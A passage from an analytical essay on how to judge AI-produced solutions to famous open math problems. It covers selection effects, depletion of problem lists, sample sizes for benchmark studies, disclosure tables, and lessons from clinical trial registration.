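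Claude and Alpöge produced the proof together. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a letter in which Alpöge describes steering the work towards combining two ideas from a simpler "toy setting" and finding the right situation in which to apply them. After that, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". His timeline runs from October 6 to November 16 and starts with a result that OpenAI had just released. The proof therefore shows what an expert and Claude could do in about six weeks with OpenAI's work to build on, not that Claude could have done the same from a generic prompt.

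An earlier attempt, which Anthropic described in August, had much less guidance. An employee mostly sent Claude messages such as "keep going". Claude tried 650 ideas that did not work, according to Scientific American, and used 60 other agents to check its work. It improved a known result about the share of zeros that satisfy the hypothesis, but the mathematician James Maynard saw no way for such approaches to lead to a full proof. OpenAI's September run on the open Millennium problems did not produce a proof either.

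The two attempts can't show whether the difference between August and November came from Alpöge's guidance or a better model, because the budgets probably differed too, and OpenAI's October results did not exist in August.

Target selection is less of a worry here than with most AI solutions. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, who argues that people could reasonably ask whether AI had been solving famous problems that happened to be easy for it, but that the Riemann hypothesis was the problem people most often named in advance as a warning sign. This is a good argument. A few other problems would have caused a similar stir, but choosing the most impressive success from a handful of famous problems is much milder selection than choosing it from thousands. Naming a problem in advance does not, however, limit the number of attempts or the amount of human help.

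The proof was also a surprise. According to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, forecasters with strong track records had given a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year. Tao had speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. People who had thought such a proof was beyond current AI had good reason to change their minds.

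Some people may have changed their minds too much after the Riemann proof. Mowshowitz reports that the probability prediction markets gave to a solution of the P versus NP problem before 2028 rose from 5% to over 50% within about a week. (The problem asks whether every question whose answers are easy to check is also easy to solve.) He calls this an overreaction, though he thinks 5% was too low. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow advises readers not to expect a solution soon. The Riemann proof provides little information about reliability or growth, and traders need estimates of both to predict when another problem will be solved.

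### How much luck could explain

If people make M attempts and each has a chance p of success, the chance of at least one success is at most M × p. This holds even if the attempts are not independent, because the chance that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their chances. For example, 4,000 attempts with a one-in-a-million chance each have at most a 0.4% chance of producing a success. If one of them does succeed, the chance per attempt was probably much higher than one in a million.

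The table gives the chance of at least one success, assuming that the attempts are independent.

| Chance per attempt | 1 attempt | 4,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.4% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.001% | 3.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% | 33% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 98% |
| 1 in 10 | 10% | Almost 100% |

If an AI makes 4,000 attempts, at least one success is almost certain whether the chance per attempt is one in a thousand or one in ten, so a success is almost no evidence for one rate over the other. If it makes only one attempt, a success is a hundred times as likely at one in ten as at one in a thousand. The same proof can be weak or strong evidence of reliability depending on the number of attempts, which announcements often leave out.

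The bound also gives a minimum chance of success per attempt. For 4,000 attempts to have even a 5% chance of producing a success, that minimum is one in 80,000. With a million attempts, it falls to one in 20 million, which hardly rules anything out.

It is not obvious which attempts to include in M. If the question is whether luck explains the Riemann proof, M is the number of attempts at the Riemann hypothesis. But if solving any of fifty famous problems would have been equally impressive, M should include attempts at all fifty.

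### The Jacobian conjecture

A long proof is unlikely to be produced by luck, because every step has to be right. A counterexample could in principle be one lucky guess, so the Jacobian conjecture is a harder test of the argument from possibility.

The Jacobian conjecture is about maps whose coordinates are given by polynomials. The Jacobian determinant of such a map measures how much it stretches or shrinks volume near each point. The conjecture was that if this determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map reverses the first one. In July 2026, Alpöge announced a counterexample in three dimensions. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that he used Claude Fable 5.

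In *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) checked the map in Isabelle, a proof checker separate from Lean. They note that the announcement credited the mathematician Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Claude Fable with work leading to the map.

A computer can test a huge number of candidate maps in what would still count as one attempt. If it tested a billion candidates, each with a one-in-a-billion chance of working, M × p would be 1 and the bound would be useless. Tao wrote in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog What's new, that the map is extremely quick to verify but that brute force would be highly unlikely to find it. If he is right, Claude had some way of narrowing the search, and its success is evidence of mathematical ability.

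The map is still evidence about one conjecture that happened to be false. It doesn't show how many other conjectures people had given Claude without success, or how well Claude would do on a true conjecture, which has no counterexample and needs a general proof. Later results are more informative on that last point, since Leech and colleagues count only 78 counterexamples among the 372 results that OpenAI released in October.

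### Mathematicians also publish only their successes

Unreported failures don't affect whether a proof is correct, how important it is, or whether its author was capable of finding it. Nobody asked Andrew Wiles for his success rate when he proved Fermat's Last Theorem, and we don't need to ask AI companies for theirs to answer these questions either.

It breaks down when people use a success to judge reliability, because a human career limits the number of attempts. Suppose a mathematician makes serious attempts at 40 important problems in a lifetime and solves one. The 5% rule from the previous calculation gives a minimum chance of success of one in 800 per attempt. For a company that makes 4,000 attempts, the minimum is a hundred times lower. A reader who knows nothing about either set of failures can therefore infer more from the mathematician's success.

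The difference is larger because a failed attempt sets a mathematician back more than it does a company. A mathematician who spends ten years on the Riemann hypothesis and fails may have little else to show for those years, so few people try without a promising idea. A company can more easily include long shots, and many of its attempts may have had almost no chance from the start. The comparison would be fairer if both sides had made a similar number of attempts and risked a similar amount on each, or if the company published enough for readers to adjust for the difference.

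Mathematicians as a group also make a very large number of attempts, and the public hears mainly about the few that succeed. But nobody concludes from Wiles's proof that a typical mathematician could have found it. People do generalize from one AI run to the whole model, with some reason, since another run uses an identical copy. This also makes reliability much easier to measure than it is for a person, who can't forget a proof and start again. Epoch AI ran GPT-6 Astra six times on Erdős Problem 74, and it succeeded every time.

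Companies are also promoting a tool. Henry Wilton, one of the mathematicians in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), called information about problem selection and failure rates "a necessary requirement for any serious scientific discussion of their tools". That seems right, although a serious discussion of the proofs themselves doesn't require that information.

### Two refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

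When two companies solve the same problem independently, luck is a much less likely explanation. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula made of three-part clauses can be satisfied by setting each variable to true or false. Trying every combination for n variables takes about 2^n steps. The hypothesis was that every algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c greater than zero, but both companies found algorithms whose running time grows more slowly than 2^(cn) for every such c.

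Anthropic released its paper after OpenAI announced its result on October 26, according to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). But Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) dates the discovery of the core algorithm to October 16, so Anthropic's model did not simply copy OpenAI's paper. The model used 14 million output tokens and had no human input. Its discovery is stronger evidence of what a model can do alone than the Riemann proof is.

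If each company had made 4,000 attempts, each with a one-in-a-million chance of success, the chance that both would succeed independently would be at most 0.4% of 0.4%, or about one in 60,000. Cost is another reason to doubt that the chance was so low. At the $50 per million tokens implied by Willison's estimate for the Navier–Stokes run, an attempt using 14 million tokens would cost about $700. A million such attempts would cost $700 million, which Anthropic is unlikely to have spent on one problem. Four thousand attempts would cost $2.8 million, so a chance of one in a thousand remains quite possible.

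The two systems were probably not fully independent, because both companies train their models on much of the same literature. If the literature contained an overlooked route to the answer, both models could have found it. That would suggest that the problem was easier than its reputation, rather than that the models were lucky. Two researchers, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali, posted simpler proofs within days. This fits the explanation, although simplifying a proof is usually easier than finding one.

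The pair of successes is also selected. People noticed it because both companies succeeded, and there is no public list of problems that both tried and only one solved. The second success makes it even less plausible that the chance of success is tiny, but it doesn't establish a success rate.

A month later, both companies released proofs of Valiant's conjecture that VP and VNP are different, an algebraic relative of P versus NP. Aaronson (2026) explains in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that each proof gives a minimum size for circuits that compute a quantity called the permanent, and that Anthropic's minimum is higher. The different minimums suggest that neither company copied the other's argument. But OpenAI's release came later on the same day as Anthropic's, so the timing alone cannot show whether one company had heard about the other's progress.

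### How counts can understate ability

A count of solved problems includes only results that companies have released. Anyone who counted on October 20 would have missed the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, although Anthropic's model had found the main algorithm four days earlier. Companies may withhold other results for much longer.

Small budgets also make models look weaker. Xiaolei Wu, another contributor to Proofs and Prompts, had repeatedly used ChatGPT to try to settle a well-known question about Thompson's group F. OpenAI's October release contained an answer. Wu guessed that the earlier attempts had lacked the newest model or enough tokens. A record of those attempts would show only failures, even though a system that could solve the problem may already have existed.

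Some problems stay unsolved because nobody has given them to a capable model. After OpenAI disproved the unit distance conjecture in May, Anthropic employees said that Claude Mythos could solve it too, often by a different route. According to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos reportedly solves OpenAI's landmark Erdős problem*, one of them called this a sign of "serious overhang", meaning that models could already do more mathematics than people had asked of them. The employees knew by then that AI could solve the problem, which helps in choosing what to try. But if Mythos could have solved it earlier, the date of the first solution is a poor guide to when models gained the ability.

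A strict count of resolutions also leaves out near misses. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Aaronson recalls a dinner on the eve of the announcement at which somebody asked whether an AI proof was still several years away. He warned against being sure of that, because AI had already proved that the zeros lie within 3/8 of the line where the hypothesis puts them. That October result did not count as a resolution of the Riemann hypothesis, but it was a better guide than the forecasts to what happened the following month.

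## What data would show whether ability is rising?

Each time a model solves an open problem, the list of open problems left for the next model changes. Comparing the number or share of attempted problems that successive models solve can therefore fail to show whether ability is rising.

### Depletion

Depletion is the change in a list of open problems as the easier ones are solved and removed. Suppose a list contains 100 easy problems and 100 hard ones. Model 1 solves 80% of the easy problems and 1% of the hard ones, and the editors then remove those 81 problems. Model 2 is better at both kinds and would solve 90% of the easy problems and 3% of the hard ones.

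| Test | Easy | Hard | Solved | Success rate per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 on the original list | 100 | 100 | 81 | 40.5% |
| Model 2 on what is left | 20 | 99 | about 21 | 17.6% |
| Model 2 on the original list | 100 | 100 | 93 | 46.5% |

Someone who saw only the first two rows would conclude that ability had fallen by more than half. The number of new solutions also falls, from 81 to 21. The cumulative total rises from 81 to 102, but it would have risen even if model 2 had been much worse than model 1.

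The calculation assumes that success is independent within each group, so an easy problem that model 1 failed to solve is no harder for model 2 than any other easy problem. But the problems model 1 failed to solve are probably harder. At the other extreme, model 2 solves everything that model 1 solved, plus ten more easy problems and two more hard ones. It then scores 12 out of 119, or 10.1%, on the problems model 1 left unsolved.

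Splitting the results by difficulty helps only in the first case, where model 2 would still solve 90% of the remaining easy problems and 3% of the remaining hard ones. In the second case, it solves ten of the 20 remaining easy problems, so even the rate for easy problems seems to fall, from 80% to 50%.

Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) produced a real series of this kind in *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, although they were not trying to compare models. They drew 200 conjectures at random from recent papers and gave them to GPT-5.6 Sol. They then gave the unresolved conjectures to a stronger model, and those that were still unresolved to an even stronger one.

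| Model | Conjectures | Candidate solutions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 200 | 82 | 41% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Pro | 118 | 26 | 22% |
| GPT-6 Astra Pro | 92 | 17 | 18% |

The share more than halves as the models get stronger. The two later models could read the earlier attempts but could not search the web, so the conditions were not identical. A second copy of the same model, rather than an expert, reviewed each solution, and 84% passed.

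FrontierMath Erdős is also being depleted. By October 29, 17 of its 68 conjectures had been solved, including the two that gave GPT-6 Astra its 3% score. The same run would score zero on the remaining 51.

New problems also enter the lists. OpenConjecture, a dataset by Jenne and colleagues, adds conjectures from new papers every week. By June 21 it held 1,924 that had passed two rounds of filtering, mostly from papers posted since February. Additions can raise or lower a success rate. In the invented list, model 2 scores 46.9% if the editors replace the 81 solved problems with new easy ones, and 11.7% if they replace them with hard ones.

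### A study that could measure a trend

To measure a trend in ability, researchers would have to use a fixed list of problems. They would choose the problems by a written rule, check the statements, rate each problem's difficulty, and publish the list with a date before any model tried the problems. Solved problems would stay on the list until the study ended.

A random draw is the easiest rule to defend because the result applies to the whole collection the problems came from. Jenne and colleagues first drew 200 papers and then one conjecture from each, so that papers with many conjectures would not dominate. Results on Bloom's selection for FrontierMath Erdős are weak evidence about Erdős problems in general, but the selection contains the problems whose solutions mathematicians would most like to see.

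A random sample also includes badly worded conjectures. Some of the counterexamples in Jenne and colleagues' sample were objects that the conjectures were probably meant to exclude, such as the trivial group, which has a single element, or a network with a single point. Unless someone corrects such statements in advance, a newer model that is only better at finding loopholes will look better at mathematics.

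The researchers would then run an older and a newer model on every problem, with the same tools and budget. Because prices differ between models, they would have to choose between equal spending and equal computing. Equal spending shows what a customer gets for the money, while an equal number of tokens is closer to a comparison of the models themselves. Researchers can report both if they record the tokens used and money spent when each problem is solved. *OEIS Open* recorded the spending at each solution, so readers can estimate the success rate under any smaller spending limit. The estimate is imperfect because the agents had information about their budget and may have paced their work to fit it.

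Each model would attempt each problem several times. The researchers would publish every outcome, including attempts cut short by technical faults, and would report results separately for each level of difficulty.

Among the larger lists, *OEIS Open* comes closest to this design. It kept the conjectures that AlphaProof Nexus had already resolved, and every model it tested had a training cutoff before those proofs were published. The share of conjectures solved rose from 9% for AlphaProof Nexus, which used a Gemini model from February 2026, to 30% for Claude Opus 4.8, released in May. The cost per solved conjecture was similar, and the rise is too large to be chance on identical problems.

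But the two systems used different software around the model, so the gap does not measure the models alone. Adamczewski also found that the newest models led the previous generation by only a few percentage points on the random subset of 100. The rise on these mostly neglected conjectures may not extend to problems that many people had tried.

### Leaked solutions and held-back problems

A fixed list works only until solutions to its problems enter the training data of later models. To address this, Adamczewski and Bloom propose leaving out any conjecture solved before a model's training cutoff.

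This removes the leak but can bring back depletion in a new form. Suppose researchers drop the 81 problems that model 1 solved from the invented list. On the other 119, model 1's original run scores zero and model 2 scores 17.6%. The true gap on the full list is six percentage points, so the filter nearly triples it. The bias favors the newer model whenever the dropped problems include ones the older model solved.

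The usable part of a list can also shrink quickly. After exclusions, Yao and colleagues had 33 of their 40 solved problems left for Kimi K3 (June), 16 for GLM-5.3 (August) and five for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (September). The months are those of each model's training cutoff or release date.

A model's failure on a problem is informative even after the solution has leaked. Epoch AI points out that if a later model fails on a problem an earlier one solved, the later model is presumably weaker, since a leaked solution could only have helped it. If each model made only one attempt, though, the failure could also be bad luck.

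Researchers can reduce the problem by keeping part of the list private, so that nobody outside the study can train a model on it and companies find it harder to target the list. Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Tao expects AI to be especially prone to this, partly because the industry's financial incentives reward results that are easy to quote.

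Epoch AI already does this with Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of difficult problems with known answers. OpenAI has exclusive access to 28 of the 48 problems, and Epoch AI holds back the other 20. According to Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5.2 Pro solved five of OpenAI's 28 (18%) and ten of the 20 held back (50%). If access had inflated the score, the model should have done better on OpenAI's problems. But the two sets may not be equally hard, so the comparison cannot rule out a smaller effect. Dividing the problems at random would make the comparison more reliable.

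Open problems are hard to hold back as test questions because famous ones, such as the Riemann hypothesis, are already public, and anyone may publish a solution. Researchers can hold back only questions that few people know about, such as those that First Proof collects from mathematicians' unpublished work. Those questions have no long record of failed human attempts, so a held-back list can show progress on ordinary research questions but not on famous ones.

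A held-back problem is also less secure after its first use, because a company can see what people send to a model on its servers. Researchers would therefore need to test the older and newer models at about the same time, or get the companies to agree not to keep the questions.

### How many problems would the study need?

Suppose the older model solves 3% of the problems and the newer one 6%. The researchers want an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and they accept a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is none. If each model gets its own random sample of problems, the number needed per model is approximately

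n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, and 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and 0.84 from the 80% chance. For success rates of 3% and 6%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.0855 / 0.0009, or about 745 problems per model. Bloom had only 652 open Erdős problems to choose from.

With 68 problems per model, a single run of FrontierMath Erdős would have only about a 13% chance of detecting this doubling of ability. The newer model would have to solve about 17% of the problems for that chance to reach 80%.

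Detecting a rise takes fewer problems on lists where models already do well. A rise from 30% to 44%, for example, takes about 183 problems per model to detect. But those lists tend to consist of neglected problems, where a trend is least interesting.

Testing both models on the same problems removes the risk that one gets an easier sample. It can also reduce the number of problems needed, depending on how much the models' successes overlap. If the newer model solves everything the older one solves, six additional successes are enough for significance at the 5% level, and about 260 problems give an 80% chance of finding at least six. If the models' successes are unrelated, the study needs about 750 problems, about half the 1,490 that two separate samples would require.

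Repeated attempts help less than one might expect. If each of n problems gets m attempts, the results contain about as much information as single attempts at

n × m / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

problems. The correlation ρ measures how alike the outcomes of attempts at the same problem are. It is 0 if the model has the same chance on every problem, and 1 if the model always solves some problems and never solves the others. With five attempts per problem, a list counts as five times as long if ρ is 0, but only about 1.2 times as long if ρ is 0.8. GPT-6 Astra's very uneven results on Bloom's list suggest a high ρ.

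Repeated attempts are more useful for showing that a difference between two models on one problem is real. If the newer model succeeds in all five attempts and the older one fails in all five, luck is a poor explanation, because two equally good models would produce that result less than 1% of the time.

Neither pairing nor repetition creates more hard problems. Even 260 problems is nearly four times the number that Bloom considered difficult and interesting enough to include. Related problems, such as the seven on Sidon sets in Bloom's list, make the shortage worse. Pairing and repetition also don't correct for leaked solutions, or for a list from which earlier models have already removed the problems they could solve.

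Ordinary open problems are more plentiful. OpenConjecture's 1,924 filtered conjectures would be enough for two separate samples of 745. Yao and colleagues' collection has 6,162 records labeled open, but it may contain duplicates, and the labels were taken from the original sources without being rechecked.

### What every announcement should report

Most announcements will never be part of such a study, but they could still include enough information for readers to calculate a success rate. The table lists the minimum information needed, with GPT-6 Astra's scored run on FrontierMath Erdős as an example.

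| Item | GPT-6 Astra on FrontierMath Erdős |
|---|---|
| Problems considered | 652 open Erdős problems |
| Selection rule | Bloom's judgment of difficulty and interest, before testing |
| Problems tried | 68 conjectures from 65 problems |
| Solved fully | 2 |
| Solved partly | Not measured, because the checker accepts only complete proofs or disproofs |
| Found in the literature | None; nobody knew of a solution in August 2026 |
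| Attempts | 68, one per conjecture |
| Total cost, including failures | Roughly $20,000 by Epoch AI's figure, but over $36,000 at Astra's real prices |
| Human help | None during the attempts |

The first three rows matter because a company can narrow its list before the first attempt, as Google DeepMind did with its sequence conjectures. The next three prevent anyone from counting a special case or an old paper as a new solution. The rows on attempts and cost should include failed runs on problems the model eventually solved and runs on problems it never solved.

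For a small experiment, the disclosure can be very short. In Bubeck and colleagues' collection, Sébastien Bubeck describes giving GPT-5 Pro a recent paper on optimization and asking it to improve the main theorem. The model got about halfway to the best possible result, which had already appeared in a later version of the paper. Bubeck adds that this was his first experiment of the kind and that he had tried no other paper, so readers know the denominator is one paper.

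AGMAI's recommendations cover many of the items in the table. The table adds the number of problems considered, and it includes the total cost of the failures as well as the cost of each result.

### What medicine learned from registering trials

A report written after the results are known can still be selective, because its writers can decide late what counts as a success or which runs were only preliminary. Medical researchers faced the same problem in clinical trials. In 2005, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors began to require that, to publish in its member journals, researchers publicly register a trial before enrolling the first patient. The registry lists the trial's main outcome, so others can see if the researchers later switch to a different one or never publish.

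*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, none of them registered in advance, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome. Of the 25 published from 2000 onward, all registered before publication, only two (8%) did.

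Twelve of the later 25 trials showed a benefit on another outcome related to heart disease. Without registration, researchers might have presented that outcome as the main one, and the later trials would have looked nearly as successful as the earlier ones. An AI company does something similar if it sets out to solve a problem, proves a variant, and announces the variant as the result.

Kaplan and Irvin do not claim that registration caused the drop. The sample was small, and other things changed around 2000, including the quality of ordinary care, which may have made new treatments harder to distinguish from old ones.

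Broader comparisons show a smaller effect of registration, or none. Dechartres, Ravaud and colleagues (2016), in *Association between trial registration and treatment effect estimates*, compared trials within 32 meta-analyses. Treatments tended to look more effective in trials registered late or not at all. The ratio of the odds ratios was 0.81, where a value below 1 means a larger apparent benefit in those trials. The 95% interval ran from 0.65 to 1.02, so the result is compatible with no difference. Odutayo, Emdin and colleagues (2017), in *Association Between Trial Registration and Positive Study Findings*, found little evidence that registered and unregistered trials differ in how often they report positive findings. Registration by itself may therefore change less than Kaplan and Irvin's figures suggest.

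Drug trials provide better evidence for the value of a complete denominator. To get a drug approved in the United States, a company must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the results of all its mid-stage and late-stage trials, whether it publishes them or not. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) compared those results with the ones published in journals. Journals had published the two positive trials of one drug, vilazodone, but not the five negative ones, so a doctor who relied on journals would have seen two successes in two trials instead of two in seven.

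Across four newer antidepressants, journals reported all 15 positive trials in line with the FDA's conclusions, but only seven of the 15 negative ones (47%). For older antidepressants, they had reported only 11% of negative trials accurately. Turner and colleagues cannot say how much of the improvement came from trial registration, because it spread in the same period as a 2007 US law that required companies to report trial results. They could measure the bias only because the FDA had a record of every trial, and no such record exists for AI attempts at open problems.

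Medicine's experience also shows that a registration rule takes time to work. *Registration of published randomized trials*, a review of earlier studies, found that the share of published trials that were registered rose from 25% in 2005 to 52% in 2015. *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes* examined 362 trials published in digestive and liver disease journals between 2017 and 2021. Researchers had registered 86% of them, but a fifth of those registrations came late, when early results could already have influenced what they registered.

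An AI company could register a run by recording the model version, the list of problems, the budget, the number of attempts and the definition of success before the run starts. To keep the problems secret from rivals, it could publish only a cryptographic hash of the list, a short code that doesn't reveal the contents but would no longer match if someone changed them. The company would then release the list with the results.

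Registration would be harder to enforce than in medicine. Companies announce mathematical results on their own websites, and a journal would have little reason to reject a correct proof just because nobody had registered the attempt. Registration is more reasonable to expect for claims about success rates and trends than for proofs.

### What disclosure costs and who could run the study

A company can easily provide most of the information in the reporting table because it already has records of what it ran and what it paid. The greater drawback is commercial, because a list of failures shows rivals where a model is weak, and buyers may compare an honest 6% success rate with a competitor's list of successes that gives no rate. Companies would risk less by disclosing if they all did so at once.

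Another reason to seal the list until the run is over is that a mathematics student might abandon a good problem after learning that a company plans to spend heavily on it.

A large laboratory could afford the study. Running two models once on each of 745 problems, with a limit of $300 per attempt, would cost at most $447,000, about 3% of Willison's estimate for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run. Less ambitious attempts are far cheaper. In Jenne and colleagues' experiment, the median cost per conjecture was between $0.41 and $1.71, depending on the model, but the answers were in prose and still needed an expert to check them.

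Having experts check proofs written in prose could cost more than the computing. For the October round of First Proof, thirty experts met for two days to grade five systems on ten problems, or about 1.2 expert-days per answer. At that rate, grading 1,490 answers would take about 1,800 expert-days. First Proof has begun to deduct points for wrong answers, which should reduce the work by discouraging doubtful submissions. Proofs written in Lean need almost no human checking, but someone still has to write and review a formal statement of every problem.

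Only companies can test their unreleased models, but they also have the strongest interest in the outcome, so an outside group would be a more credible owner of the list. Epoch AI has the software and has already tested a model before its release, although it also sells OpenAI access to its checking programs. First Proof is independent and plans another round for January 2027, but ten problems per round are too few to detect a modest trend. It also publishes its problems and their solutions after each round, so it cannot safely reuse them for later models. A public body could plausibly take on the sampling, since Jenne and several of her colleagues work at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, which belongs to the US government.

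An outside group would depend on companies to keep their older models available. Downloadable models avoid this difficulty, and researchers can run them on their own computers without showing held-back problems to a company. But they lag behind the leading models. First Proof's reviewers judged the system built on Kimi K3 to be generally less capable in October 2026 than GPT-5.2 Pro, the leading model of December 2025. A trend measured only on downloadable models would therefore show what the leading models could do many months earlier.
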